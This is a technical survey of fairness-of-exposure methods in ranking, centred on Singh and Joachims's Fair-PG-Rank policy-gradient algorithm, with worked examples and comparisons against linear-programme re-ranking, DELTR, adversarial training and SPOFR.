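The expohedron is the set of all exposures that some policy can give the items. Each point in it consists of $N$ exposures, while the matrix has $N^2$ entries. The exposures always add up to the same total, so the set has only $N-1$ dimensions, and a lottery over at most $N$ lists can reach any point in it. A target lies in the set exactly when its total matches and, for every $k$, its $k$ smallest exposures add up to at least the sum of the $k$ smallest position weights. The target for relevances 0.9 and 0.3 fails at $k=1$, because it gives the less relevant item an exposure of 0.408 and even last place gives 0.631.

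The same work replaces random draws with a planned rotation through the lists. If two lists should be shown equally often, ten random draws split five and five only about a quarter of the time, whereas strict alternation always does. In the tests, exposure reached its target faster with rotation than with sampling, which should help most with rare queries.

This version handles individual items. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to groups. The extended method approximates the whole trade-off between utility and fairness in 0.28 seconds per query on TREC and 0.56 on MSLR, compared with 1.23 and 4.45 seconds for a standard solver.

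Other researchers keep the matrix and replace the solver. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with a table of positive numbers and alternately divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum, until every row and column adds up to 1. Starting from the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), two rounds come within 0.01 of the final matrix, which has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. The steps are simple and run well in parallel. In *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm*, Uehara, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) report a speed-up of about 1,000 times over commercial software. About a factor of ten came from a graphics processor, which only their method used. The speed-up may also not carry over in full because their method maximises the sum of the logarithms of the items' expected clicks and has no exposure constraint. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal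 Recommender Systems* (2026) makes the same substitution for platforms that match people with each other, and describes the linear programmes as prohibitive at scale.

The methods that need the least computation sort items by relevance plus a bonus, without building the matrix, and adjust the bonus as exposure accumulates. The optimal policy for the six applicants sorts in much the same way. Simple controllers, which raise the scores of items that have fallen behind in exposure, came very close to the optimum in the 2022 expohedron tests. But in tests of group fairness on the web search data, Mai and colleagues found that a controller was far less fair than the other methods.

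Usunier, Do and Dohmatob (2022), in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*, give this idea a theoretical basis with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. The algorithm improves a mixture of lists by repeatedly adding the single list that would help most, which it finds with one sort. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) had already used the algorithm to produce a lottery without a separate decomposition, but it computed the lottery for all users at once. Usunier and colleagues instead show each new list to the next user who arrives, and store only about one number per user and per item. They prove that the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ requests, so halving it takes four times as many requests. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) uses a similar running account to balance providers' income, filling the list one place at a time.

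Even these methods need a relevance score for every candidate they consider. Togashi, Abe and Saito (2024), in *Scalable and Provably Fair Exposure Control for Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, point out that a large recommender can't store them all. A million users and a million items make a trillion scores, and a matrix for the top ten places would need ten trillion entries. They control exposure while training the recommender, with a penalty that grows as an item's average predicted score moves away from zero. The penalty uses scores as a stand-in for exposure and pushes towards equal exposure regardless of the items' merit.

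## How does policy gradient train a fair ranker?

The linear programme needs every candidate's relevance and group to compute each ranking policy. The Fair-PG-Rank algorithm, which Singh and Joachims introduced in 2019, needs them only in training. It trains a scoring model on past queries where both are known, and the model then scores new candidates from their ordinary features. The site uses those scores to draw a random list, without solving an optimisation problem.

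### The objective

Singh and Joachims start from a constrained problem: among the policies whose average disparity over the training queries is at most some limit $\delta$, find the one with the highest average utility. They then turn the constraint into a penalty and maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\Big(U(\pi\mid q)-\lambda\,D(\pi\mid q)\Big).$$

$N$ is the number of training queries, $U$ is the expected NDCG of the policy's lists, and $D$ is the one-sided disparity, which is positive only when the group with more merit gets more than its share of exposure. The trade-off weight $\lambda$ sets how much disparity counts against utility. With $\lambda=0$, the method is PG-Rank, an ordinary learning-to-rank algorithm.

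### Why sorting gives no usable gradient

Models like this learn by gradient ascent. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective, then moves the parameters in the direction that increases it. This fails if the ranker sorts by score.

Suppose items A and B from the previous section, with relevance 0.8 and 0.6, are each the only member of their group. DCG is 1.179 with A first and 1.105 with B first. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.9, raising B's score to 1.95 doesn't change the order, so DCG stays the same. Once B's score passes 2.0, DCG drops by 0.074. The derivative of DCG with respect to B's score is therefore zero everywhere except at the tie, where it doesn't exist. Exposure also jumps at the tie, so the disparity has no usable gradient either.

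Older learning-to-rank methods replace the metric with a smooth surrogate, such as an upper bound on the ranking error. A fairness penalty would need its own surrogate. Singh and Joachims instead make the ranker random, because a random policy's expected DCG and exposure do change smoothly with the scores.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The scoring model $h_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, can be any differentiable model, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. It gives item $i$ a score $h_i$. The Plackett-Luce model turns the scores into a probability for every list $r$:

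$$\pi_\theta(r\mid q)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{h_{r(k)}}}{e^{h_{r(k)}}+e^{h_{r(k+1)}}+\dots+e^{h_{r(n)}}},$$

where $r(k)$ is the item in position $k$. Each factor is the softmax probability of drawing that item from the ones still left.

Suppose three items have scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The item with score 2 is ranked first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. The item with score 1 is then ranked above the last item with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731. The sorted list therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the sorted list almost certain, so the model can learn how random its rankings should be as well as which items to prefer.

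*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data (2017)* notes that the list sorted by score is always the most probable one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings (2026)* proves that the chance of one item preceding another depends only on the gap between their scores, regardless of the other items.

A program can sample a list by drawing the items one at a time. A quicker method, which Oosterhuis and colleagues describe, adds independent Gumbel noise to each score and sorts the items once by their noisy scores. The resulting lists have exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

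*Hidden Disparities in Ranking (2026)* quantifies the smoothness. With position weights scaled to sum to 1, the total change in the exposures of $m$ items is at most $\sqrt{m-1}$ times the largest change in any score, whereas sorting has no such limit.

### The gradient of utility

Write $\Delta(r)$ for the NDCG of list $r$. The expected utility is $\sum_r \pi_\theta(r)\,\Delta(r)$, and its gradient is

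$$\nabla_\theta U=\sum_r \Delta(r)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(r).$$

*Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness (2021)* notes that the exact gradient sums over every possible list, and ten candidates have 3,628,800 of them. Sampling would avoid this, but the sum as written isn't an average over lists drawn from the policy, because $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(r)$ isn't a probability.

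The log-derivative trick fixes that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting gives

$$\nabla_\theta U=\sum_r \pi_\theta(r)\,\Delta(r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\Delta(r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r)\big].$$

This gradient is an average over lists drawn from the policy, so the program can estimate it by sampling $S$ lists, multiplying each list's NDCG by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. The method never differentiates the metric, so it works with any ranking metric, including ones that don't split into a sum over items.

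The log-probability has a simple gradient. For the score of item $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(r)}{\partial h_i}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{\text{rank}(i)}p_k(i),$$

where $p_k(i)$ is the probability of drawing item $i$ at step $k$. In the three-item example, the sorted list gives +0.335 for the first item, +0.024 for the second and −0.359 for the third. A step in this direction makes the list more likely, and the list's NDCG sets the size of the step. The chain rule then carries the change from the scores back to the parameters.

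With only A and B, everything depends on the gap $s=h_A-h_B$. A comes first with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.881 at a gap of 2. The log-probability has slope $1-p=0.119$ for the list with A first and $-p=-0.881$ for the other. Using plain DCG as the utility, the gradient on the gap is

$$0.881\times 0.119\times 1.179-0.119\times 0.881\times 1.105=0.0078.$$

It is positive, so training for utility alone widens the gap.

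### The gradient of disparity

Exposure is also an average over sampled lists, so the same trick applies. For a single list $r$, let $E_r(G)$ be the average position weight that the members of group $G$ receive, and let $M(G)$ be their average merit. The two groups' ratios of exposure to merit then differ by

$$g_r=\frac{E_r(G_0)}{M(G_0)}-\frac{E_r(G_1)}{M(G_1)}.$$

Let $\bar g$ be the average of $g_r$ over the policy's lists, and let $\xi$ be +1 if $G_0$ has at least as much merit on average as $G_1$, and −1 otherwise. The disparity is then $\max(0,\xi\,\bar g)$, and its gradient is

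$$\nabla_\theta D=\mathbb{1}\big[\xi\,\bar g>0\big]\;\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g_r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the group with more merit gets more than its share and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is zero once the policy is fair. The formula for individual fairness has the same form, with one indicator for each pair of items.

With A first, the difference is 1/0.8 − 0.631/0.6 = 0.198. With B first, it is 0.631/0.8 − 1/0.6 = −0.878. At a gap of 2, the exposures are 0.956 and 0.675, and the disparity is 0.881 × 0.198 − 0.119 × 0.878 = 0.070. The disparity is positive, so the indicator equals 1, and the gradient of the disparity with respect to the gap is 0.881 × 0.119 × (0.198 + 0.878) = 0.113.

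The indicator depends on the policy's average disparity, so the occasional lists with B first partly offset the more common ones with A first. Estimating that average from a few sampled lists will sometimes give the wrong indicator. At a gap of 2, the true disparity is positive, so the indicator should be on, but an estimate from ten lists would turn it on only 66% of the time, and an estimate from 25 lists 83% of the time.

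Because the gradient uses only sampled lists, it doesn't need the matrix of position probabilities. Fair-PG-Rank could therefore also work when attention depends on which items come earlier in the list, by using a model of that dependence to compute $E_r(G)$ for each sampled list.

Merit determines the sign $\xi$, but in the paper's published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer argued that the direction should follow group identity and historical bias. The meta-review also found the one-directional measure poorly motivated. In the final version, Singh and Joachims added that weak items at the bottom of a list have to get some exposure, and that this surplus takes nothing from anyone else. That explains why the penalty should ignore unavoidable surpluses, but it doesn't answer the reviewer who wanted the penalty tied to a particular group.

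### Baseline, entropy and the training loop

The sampled gradient is very noisy. At a gap of 2, a single sampled list gives a utility gradient of +0.140 if A comes first and −0.973 if B does, while the true gradient is 0.0078. This happens because every list has a DCG of about 1.1, so training raises the probability of whichever list it samples.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from each list's reward removes most of this noise. It leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

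$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(r)\big]=b\sum_r\nabla\pi(r)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Singh and Joachims use the query's average reward as the baseline. In the example, this baseline is 1.170, and the two possible estimates become +0.001 and +0.057. Both now have the correct sign, and their standard deviation is 20 times smaller. If the program computes the average from the same $S$ lists it uses to estimate the gradient, the expected utility gradient is multiplied by $1-1/S$, which shrinks it without changing its direction. Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this by leaving each list out of its own baseline, and later researchers have found faster and less noisy estimators.

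The entropy term is meant to keep a random policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early. If chance pushed the gap to −5, B would come first 99.3% of the time. The utility gradient would still push towards A, but it would be about 16 times smaller than at a gap of 2, so recovery would be slow. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Singh and Joachims reward the policy for staying random by adding the entropy of the softmax over the scores, times a constant $\gamma$, to the objective.

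The complete loop has five steps:

1. Pick a training query and compute a score for each candidate.
2. Draw $S$ lists from the Plackett-Luce model.
3. Compute the NDCG of each list and the exposure each group gets in it.
4. Estimate the utility gradient, subtract $\lambda$ times the disparity gradient, and add the entropy gradient.
5. Move the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeat until the results on a separate validation set stop improving.

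Singh and Joachims drew 10 lists per query for web search data and 25 for a data set of loan applicants. They set $\gamma$ to 1.0 for web search and used no regularisation for the loan data.

### How lambda decides between the two gradients

At a gap of 2, the combined gradient on the gap is $0.0078-0.113\lambda$. The gap widens if $\lambda$ is below 0.069, because the utility term is then larger than the fairness term, and narrows if $\lambda$ is above 0.069.

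The threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.069 at every gap where the disparity is positive, because both gradients contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which cancels. If $\lambda$ is below 0.069, the gap keeps growing and the policy approaches the sorted list, which has a disparity of 0.198. If $\lambda$ is above 0.069, the gap shrinks until it reaches 1.49, where A comes first 81.6% of the time. Exposure is then proportional to merit, so the indicator becomes zero. Below 1.49, only the utility gradient remains, and it pushes the gap back up.

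So in this example, $\lambda$ only determines which of two values the gap settles at. Raising it from 0.07 to 70 doesn't change where the gap settles, though it makes training fluctuate more, and neither does lowering it from 0.068 to zero. This is because expected DCG and disparity are both linear in $p$ until the disparity reaches zero, so their weighted difference is highest at one end of that range.

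Larger problems have many switches that flip at different values. For two items with merits $a>b$, each in its own group, the threshold is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{ab\,(a-b)}{a+b},$$

provided that the sorted list is unfair at all. The position weights cancel. Suppose a training set has four such queries, and the model can set each query's gap separately:

| Merits | Threshold | Disparity of the sorted list |
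|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.79 | 0.004 | 0.451 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.037 | 0.349 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.069 | 0.198 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.108 | 0.060 |

As $\lambda$ rises through 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, the average disparity falls from 0.26 to 0.15, 0.06, 0.015 and finally 0. With thousands of queries, the steps are too small to see. The queries where fairness harms users least switch to fairer rankings first, which is a sensible order.

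The entropy term also smooths the trade-off, even for a single query. With $\gamma=0.01$, the gap between A and B settles at 7.4 for $\lambda=0$, 4.2 for $\lambda=0.03$ and 2.0 for $\lambda=0.05$, and stays at 1.49 once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.055. But too large a $\gamma$ gives A less than its fair share. At $\gamma=1.0$, the gap would settle near 0.07 and A would come first only 52% of the time.

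### Why lambda is swept and not solved for

In the constrained problem, a designer sets the largest acceptable disparity $\delta$, which determines $\lambda$. Singh and Joachims instead train one policy for each of several values of $\lambda$, measure each policy's disparity, and treat that as its $\delta$. This avoids adjusting $\lambda$ during training and gives the designer a curve of trade-offs to choose from.

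One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought the designer should instead choose $\delta$ to suit the application and then solve for $\lambda$. Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection in *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*. They note that each value of $\lambda$ requires another training run, and that the search grows exponentially with the number of groups. When they trained two earlier penalty-based methods with many values of $\lambda$, larger values didn't reliably reduce disparity.

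In the two-item example, a designer who accepts a disparity of 0.10 should get a gap of 2.30, but without the entropy term no fixed $\lambda$ makes training settle at that gap. The disparity goes to 0.198 when $\lambda$ is below 0.069 and to zero when it is above. At exactly 0.069, every gap from 1.49 upwards is equally good.

Kotary and colleagues also object that a penalty on the average can leave some queries very unfair. This happens with Fair-PG-Rank in the table above, where $\lambda=0.05$ brings the average disparity down to 0.06 but leaves one query at 0.198. They add that opposite disparities in different queries cancel out, which is true of the signed averages of Yadav and colleagues but not of the 2019 measure. Kotary and colleagues' method puts the linear programme inside the training loop, so the designer can set $\delta$ directly for each query. However, it has to solve a programme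 for every new query.

### What Plackett-Luce scores cannot express

A fair lottery over $n$ items can use any $n\times n$ matrix of position probabilities, which has $(n-1)^2$ free entries. A Plackett-Luce model has only $n-1$ free parameters, the differences between item scores. With six applicants, the lottery has 25 free parameters and Plackett-Luce has 5, so Plackett-Luce cannot produce most of these matrices.

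The three-item matrix from the previous section is one of them. Matching its first column, where A, B and C come first with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, already fixes all the scores. The other two columns then come out differently:

| Item | Lottery: 1st, 2nd, 3rd | Plackett-Luce: 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.339, 0.161 |
| B | 0.300, 0.700, 0 | 0.300, 0.375, 0.325 |
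| C | 0.200, 0, 0.800 | 0.200, 0.286, 0.514 |

This matters less than it seems to. Oosterhuis and colleagues write expected utility as the sum of each item's relevance times its exposure, so if DCG and exposure use the same position weights, expected DCG depends on the ranking policy only through the $n$ exposures. These have a fixed total, so $n-1$ of them can vary freely, and Plackett-Luce has the same number of gaps between scores. Scores of 1.22, 0.97 and 0 give A, B and C exposures of 0.789, 0.742 and 0.600, the same as the lottery does. In general, Plackett-Luce can match any exposures a lottery can produce as closely as desired. For the six job applicants, it can approach the best fair lottery by scoring the best woman 0.2 above the best man and the other four far below, in order.

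Plackett-Luce policies fall short of the best fair lottery over rankings when utility and exposure use different position weights, as they do in the experiments of Kotary and colleagues. Suppose A (relevance 0.8) and B (0.7) belong to one group and C (0.5) to another, and that fairness counts only who comes first while DCG counts every position. Proportionality then requires C to come first 25% of the time. The best lottery shows A, B, C three times out of four and C, A, B otherwise, which lowers DCG by 2.3%. A Plackett-Luce policy can't always put C last when it isn't first, because a score high enough to win first place a quarter of the time often wins second place too. The best Plackett-Luce policy therefore lowers DCG by 3.5%.

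Another limit comes from using one scoring function for all queries. Suppose A (relevance 0.8) and C (0.5) belong to one group and B (0.6) to the other, and each item has the same relevance and features in every query. The fair score gap is 1.49 in a query with A and B, and 0.85 in a query with B and C. In a query with A and C, both items are in the same group, so A should always come first. But the first two gaps force a gap of 2.34 between A and C, so A comes first only 91% of the time, which lowers DCG by 0.9%. A model whose features described the whole candidate list could avoid this conflict.

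Singh and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. For any trade-off that gives fairness some weight, they construct items and queries for which no scoring function, deterministic or random, is optimal. They also trained a Plackett-Luce model on invented queries of eight items, few enough that they could check every ordering. The model did no better than the best fixed scores, and both fell well short of the optimum. Their result doesn't carry over directly to Fair-PG-Rank, which relies mainly on randomising between lists. They measure fairness list by list, so randomising between two unfair lists doesn't help.

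A Plackett-Luce model also can't guarantee that each list it samples is fair. Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness*, point out that it gives every possible ranking a probability above zero. If three male and three female applicants all have the same score, their expected exposures are equal, but on average one list in ten still has only one gender in the top three places.

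## Does training for fairness beat correcting the ranking afterwards?

If a designer knew every item's relevance exactly, no trained ranker could beat the linear programme, which finds the most useful policy that obeys the exposure rule. The case for training is that a real site has only estimates of relevance. If those estimates are too low for one group, the programme divides attention in proportion to the wrong numbers. Fair-PG-Rank computes its penalty from the labels in the training data, so the penalty rises when the model gives a group too little exposure. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* reports that re-ranking in recommender systems has a related weakness because it depends on the candidates and scores that the base model supplies.

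### Ranking quality with fairness switched off

Singh and Joachims began their 2019 experiments by setting $\lambda$ to zero, to check that policy gradients can train a decent ranker. They used a public data set from a Yahoo contest, with 19,944 training queries and 6,983 test queries. Each page has 700 features and a relevance grade from 0 to 4. They scored the most probable list for each query on NDCG@10, which counts only the first ten positions, and on expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which rewards lists where users find a good result early.

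| Method | NDCG@10 | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| RankSVM (linear) | 0.759 | 0.437 |
| PG-Rank, linear model | 0.761 | 0.450 |
| PG-Rank, small neural network | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.790 | 0.462 |

PG-Rank narrowly beat the older linear method but did worse than the tree-based one. A NeurIPS reviewer of Singh and Joachims's paper thought these baselines were too few and too old, and asked for a comparison with widely used methods such as LambdaMART.

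Policy-gradient training requires a differentiable model, which rules out decision trees, while a linear programme can correct the scores of any model. The neural network's NDCG was 2.4% below that of the trees, whereas the best fair lottery for the six job applicants lowered DCG by only 0.4%. A site that gave up its best relevance model to train for fairness could therefore lose more quality from switching models than from the fairness rule.

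### A feature that fails for one group

The main fairness experiment used synthetic data with 100 queries of ten items each, on average eight from the majority group and two from the minority group. Each item has two random numbers between 0 and 3, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its relevance is their sum, capped at 5. The model receives both numbers for majority items, but for minority items $x_2$ is always replaced with zero.

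Suppose two items, one from each group, both have $x_1=x_2=1.5$. They are equally relevant, but a model that adds the two features scores the majority item 3 and the minority item 1.5. A Plackett-Luce policy with these scores ranks the majority item ahead of the minority item 82% of the time.

Singh and Joachims trained a linear scorer, $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, at several values of $\lambda$. At small values it learned roughly equal weights, which match the true formula for relevance. As $\lambda$ rose, $\theta_1$ became much larger than $\theta_2$ and the policy became more random. If $\theta_2$ is zero, the two items in the example get the same score. Users then get somewhat worse rankings, because the model no longer uses $x_2$, which is accurate for the majority.

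For comparison, they estimated relevance with an ordinary linear regression and gave the estimates to the linear programme. The rankings became less fair as $\lambda$ rose. A short calculation shows the error in the estimates. If we ignore the cap, a regression with a constant term learns $0.75+x_1+0.625\,x_2$. The average estimate is then 3.19 for the majority and 2.25 for the minority, though the true average is about 3 for both. A programme that makes exposure proportional to these estimates gives the minority 29% less exposure than the majority, when the two groups deserve the same.

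However, the test puts post-processing at an unnecessary disadvantage. The linear programme already uses every item's group label, so the regression could have used these labels too. The regression would then have learned $x_1+x_2$ for the majority and $x_1+1.5$ for the minority, and the two averages would have matched.

The programme in the appendix should stop the group with more merit from getting more than its share of exposure, but the printed inequality stops that group from getting less. This may be a misprint. If the code followed the printed version, raising $\lambda$ would push exposure towards the group with the higher estimates, usually the majority, which alone could produce the reported failure. With the intended sign, the disparity should fall somewhat and then level off above zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correcting biased estimates leaves some unfairness,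 but weaker evidence that it increases unfairness.

One reviewer called the simulation "too much of a toy experiment to take too seriously". The simulation also covers only one kind of bias, in which the labels are correct and only a feature is wrong. If the raters undervalued the minority, the training penalty would rely on the same wrong numbers as the linear programme.

### The 2019 tests on real data

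On the Yahoo data, Singh and Joachims trained for individual fairness, which compares every pair of pages. As $\lambda$ rose, disparity on the test queries eventually fell to zero, and NDCG@10 fell too. A ranker that shuffles all pages at random also scores zero on this one-sided measure, so the useful result is how much NDCG the trained ranker keeps at each level of disparity.

The curves for training and test queries nearly overlapped, which made one reviewer suspicious. Singh and Joachims attributed the overlap to the size of the training set.

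The group-fairness experiment used German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants labeled creditworthy or not, with gender as the group. Each query contained ten applicants, drawn at a ratio of four who were not creditworthy to one who was. Fair-PG-Rank reduced disparity while losing some NDCG, with similar results over five runs. The two rival methods did not achieve this tradeoff. A reviewer found the plot confusing because post-processing seemed to improve both NDCG and disparity at one setting.

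These lists are very short for a merit-based measure. Each has only two creditworthy people, so if three of the ten belong to one group, there is about a 47% chance that none of the three is creditworthy. The group's ratio of exposure to merit is then undefined. *Individually Fair Ranking* (2021), which reused the measure, counts such lists as having no disparity.

### DELTR and the chance of coming first

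The other rival in these tests was DELTR, which Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, presented as the first method to train rankers for fair exposure. It extends an older algorithm, ListNet, which turns the scores in a list into each item's probability of being ranked first and trains these probabilities to match those implied by the judgments. DELTR adds the penalty

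$$\gamma\,\max\big(0,\ E(G_0)-E(G_1)\big)^2,$$

where $G_1$ is the protected group, $G_0$ is everyone else, and $\gamma$ plays the part of $\lambda$. An item's exposure here is only its probability of coming first, times the weight of the first position. The rule is equal exposure, so merit does not enter, and the penalty never acts against the protected group.

Zehlike and colleagues tested their method, DELTR, against FA\*IR, which re-ranks a list so that the protected group has a minimum share near the top. Among law students, with women as the protected group, re-ranking lost substantially more relevance than DELTR for the same exposure. On a search for experts, where they had deliberately placed women below equally expert men in the training lists, DELTR improved both exposure and relevance. Re-ranking got closer to equal exposure there but put slightly too many women at the top. They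 tried only three target shares for FA\*IR, ten percentage points apart, and often the lowest had no effect while the highest overshot, so a finer grid might have narrowed the gap.

One of their results bears on the broken-feature test. Engineering students from public high schools tended to get better university grades than private-school students with the same admission scores. A ranker given the type of school did better on both relevance and exposure than one without it, because it could correct for the same score predicting different grades in each group.

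Zehlike and colleagues also make a legal argument for training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had thrown out a promotion test after white firefighters scored much better than black ones. The Court allowed employers to consider racial impact while designing a test. Zehlike and colleagues compare a fair training objective to designing the test, and re-ranking to rejecting its results. The analogy is plausible, but a court could treat software differently from the written exam in that case.

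DELTR had little effect on disparity in Singh and Joachims's tests. Its penalty can be too small to matter in long lists. In a list of about 675 engineering students, a fifth of them women, the squared gap would be only about 0.0000035 even if no woman could ever come first, which is why Zehlike and colleagues used values of the penalty's weight, $\gamma$, from 3,000 to 50 million. But Singh and Joachims used lists of ten and tried weights up to a million, so the penalty's size is unlikely to explain their result.

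The more likely cause is that equal chances of coming first do not imply equal exposure. Suppose two men have chances of 0.46 and 0.04, and two women have 0.25 each. Both groups average 0.25, so the penalty is zero. Sorting by these chances puts the men in positions 1 and 4 and the women in 2 and 3, which gives the men about a quarter more exposure. The model can also shrink the penalty by dividing all its scores by 100, which makes everyone's chance of coming first almost the same but doesn't change the sorted order.

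### Training against an adversary

*Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021) sets up training as a game between two players. One chooses each item's probability of appearing at each position, to make the ranking as useful as possible subject to a fairness penalty. The other chooses the items' relevance to make the ranking as useless as possible, but its choices must match the average features of relevant items in the training data. The ranker is therefore trained for the worst case consistent with the data, which should protect it against noisy labels. For new lists, the method solves the game again without labels and produces a single fixed ranking.

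They compared methods on three data sets: Adult (income, by gender), COMPAS (criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, by race) and German Credit (by gender). They built 500 training lists and 100 test lists of ten people and repeated the process ten times. The fairness rule was equal exposure. The table gives NDCG, followed by the exposure gap, for the fairest result each method reached:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
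|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial method | 0.839, gap 0.031 | 0.789, gap 0.032 | 0.912, gap 0.029 |
| Fair-PG-Rank | 0.721, gap 0.068 | 0.696, gap 0.030 | 0.838, gap 0.031 |
| DELTR | 0.869, gap 0.155 | 0.815, gap 0.160 | 0.933, gap 0.128 |
| Linear programme on estimates | 0.896, gap 0.149 | 0.818, gap 0.158 | 0.927, gap 0.108 |

On COMPAS and German Credit, the adversarial method was about as fair as Fair-PG-Rank and had a much higher NDCG. Part of the advantage may come from its use of group labels at test time. The method solves a new problem for each list and can adapt to that list's mix of people, whereas Fair-PG-Rank applies one scoring formula to all lists.

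The last row is weak evidence about post-processing. Equal exposure does not depend on relevance, so a linear programme that enforces it exactly leaves no gap in expected exposure, however bad the relevance estimates are. The remaining gaps probably come from the baseline's set-up, which used a penalty weight of at most 0.2 instead of a strict constraint. All the baselines also came from code that Singh and Joachims published, so this is not an independent check of the 2019 comparison.

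### Putting the linear programme inside training

In Kotary and colleagues' method, SPOFR, a neural network predicts each item's relevance, and a linear programme uses the predictions to find the best policy whose exposure gap stays below a chosen limit $\delta$. The training loss is the regret, which is the DCG lost by using predicted instead of true relevances in the programme.

Regret has no useful gradient, because small changes in the predictions usually leave the programme's solution unchanged. SPOFR instead solves the programme once with the true relevances $y$ and once with $2\hat y-y$, where $\hat y$ are the predictions, and uses the difference between the two solutions to set the direction of the update. For example, if the true relevances are 0.8 and 0.6, the fairness limit is too loose to matter, and the model predicts 0.69 and 0.60, then the inputs to the second programme are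 0.58 and 0.60. Its solution puts the wrong item first, so training pushes the two predictions apart even though their order was already right. If the model predicts 0.75 and 0.60, the two solutions are the same and the predictions don't change.

The tests used simulated clicks on German Credit, grouped by loan purpose, and on MSLR, a Microsoft web-search data set, grouped by a page-quality score. SPOFR achieved higher DCG at lower disparity than DELTR and FULTR, the click-trained policy-gradient method of Yadav and colleagues. It met the limit $\delta$ on every test query, which neither DELTR nor FULTR did. Kotary and colleagues did not test Fair-PG-Rank itself. SPOFR also came close to the highest DCG that any ranking could reach, and Kotary and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks may be too easy.

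The guarantee is firm for equal exposure, which depends only on group labels. If the constraint limits exposure relative to merit, the guarantee is only as reliable as the merit values in the constraint.

SPOFR took less time to train than FULTR. On 100,000 training samples, each pass through the data took SPOFR 398 seconds, using a solver that reused earlier work, and FULTR 60 seconds. But SPOFR needed one pass and FULTR needed 18, so the totals were about 400 and 1,080 seconds. SPOFR's continuing computational burden is in serving, because it must still solve an optimisation programme for each query. *End-to-End Learning for Fair Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024) replaced the programme with a different optimiser. On MSLR, its method had about a tenth of the fairness violations of FULTR and DELTR, achieved a trade-off between fairness and ranking quality comparable to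 SPOFR's, and ran about ten times faster than SPOFR.

SPOFR falls between the two approaches. Like post-processing, it predicts relevance and then solves a fair ranking problem at serving time. It differs only in how it learns the predictions.

### Later tests of Fair-PG-Rank

*Individually Fair Ranking* compares Fair-PG-Rank with its own method, SenSTIR, which trains a model to give similar scores to lists that differ only in sensitive respects. On the data with the broken feature, Fair-PG-Rank satisfied group fairness, but its rankings changed more than an ordinary ranker's when the researchers swapped a list for its closest match under a measure that ignores the broken feature. On German Credit, with groups split at age 25, SenSTIR typically had lower group disparity at the same NDCG, even though Fair-PG-Rank is trained to reduce that disparity.

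Fair-PG-Rank did worse on MSLR, which has more than 33,000 training queries. As $\lambda$ rose, its NDCG and disparity both deteriorated, and NDCG could drop below that of a ranker with random weights. Yadav and colleagues had seen the same pattern. A large $\lambda$ multiplies the sampling noise in the disparity gradient, which may explain the deterioration. The researchers couldn't get the published code to run on the data and wrote their own version, so some of the instability could come from their implementation.

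The recent paper *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* uses the KSO-RED algorithm to train for fairness at the top of the list. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) studied the related task of recovering a ranking of individuals. Re-ranking with FA\*IR could give lower overall error there than a fairness-aware version of PageRank, but it did not remove the difference in error between groups, so the fairness-aware algorithm might still be preferable.

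In the most direct recent comparison, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Plackett-Luce training against simple re-ranking. Their greedy method fills the list from the top, comparing the best remaining candidate from each group and adding whichever gives the better mix of utility and fairness so far. Beam search does the same while keeping several partial lists. On German Credit, both re-ranking methods beat Plackett-Luce training by a clear margin over most of the range. The researchers also trained on their own objective with Fair-PG-Rank's optimiser and got similar results to those from a less noisy gradient estimator, so poor optimisation probably doesn't explain the gap.

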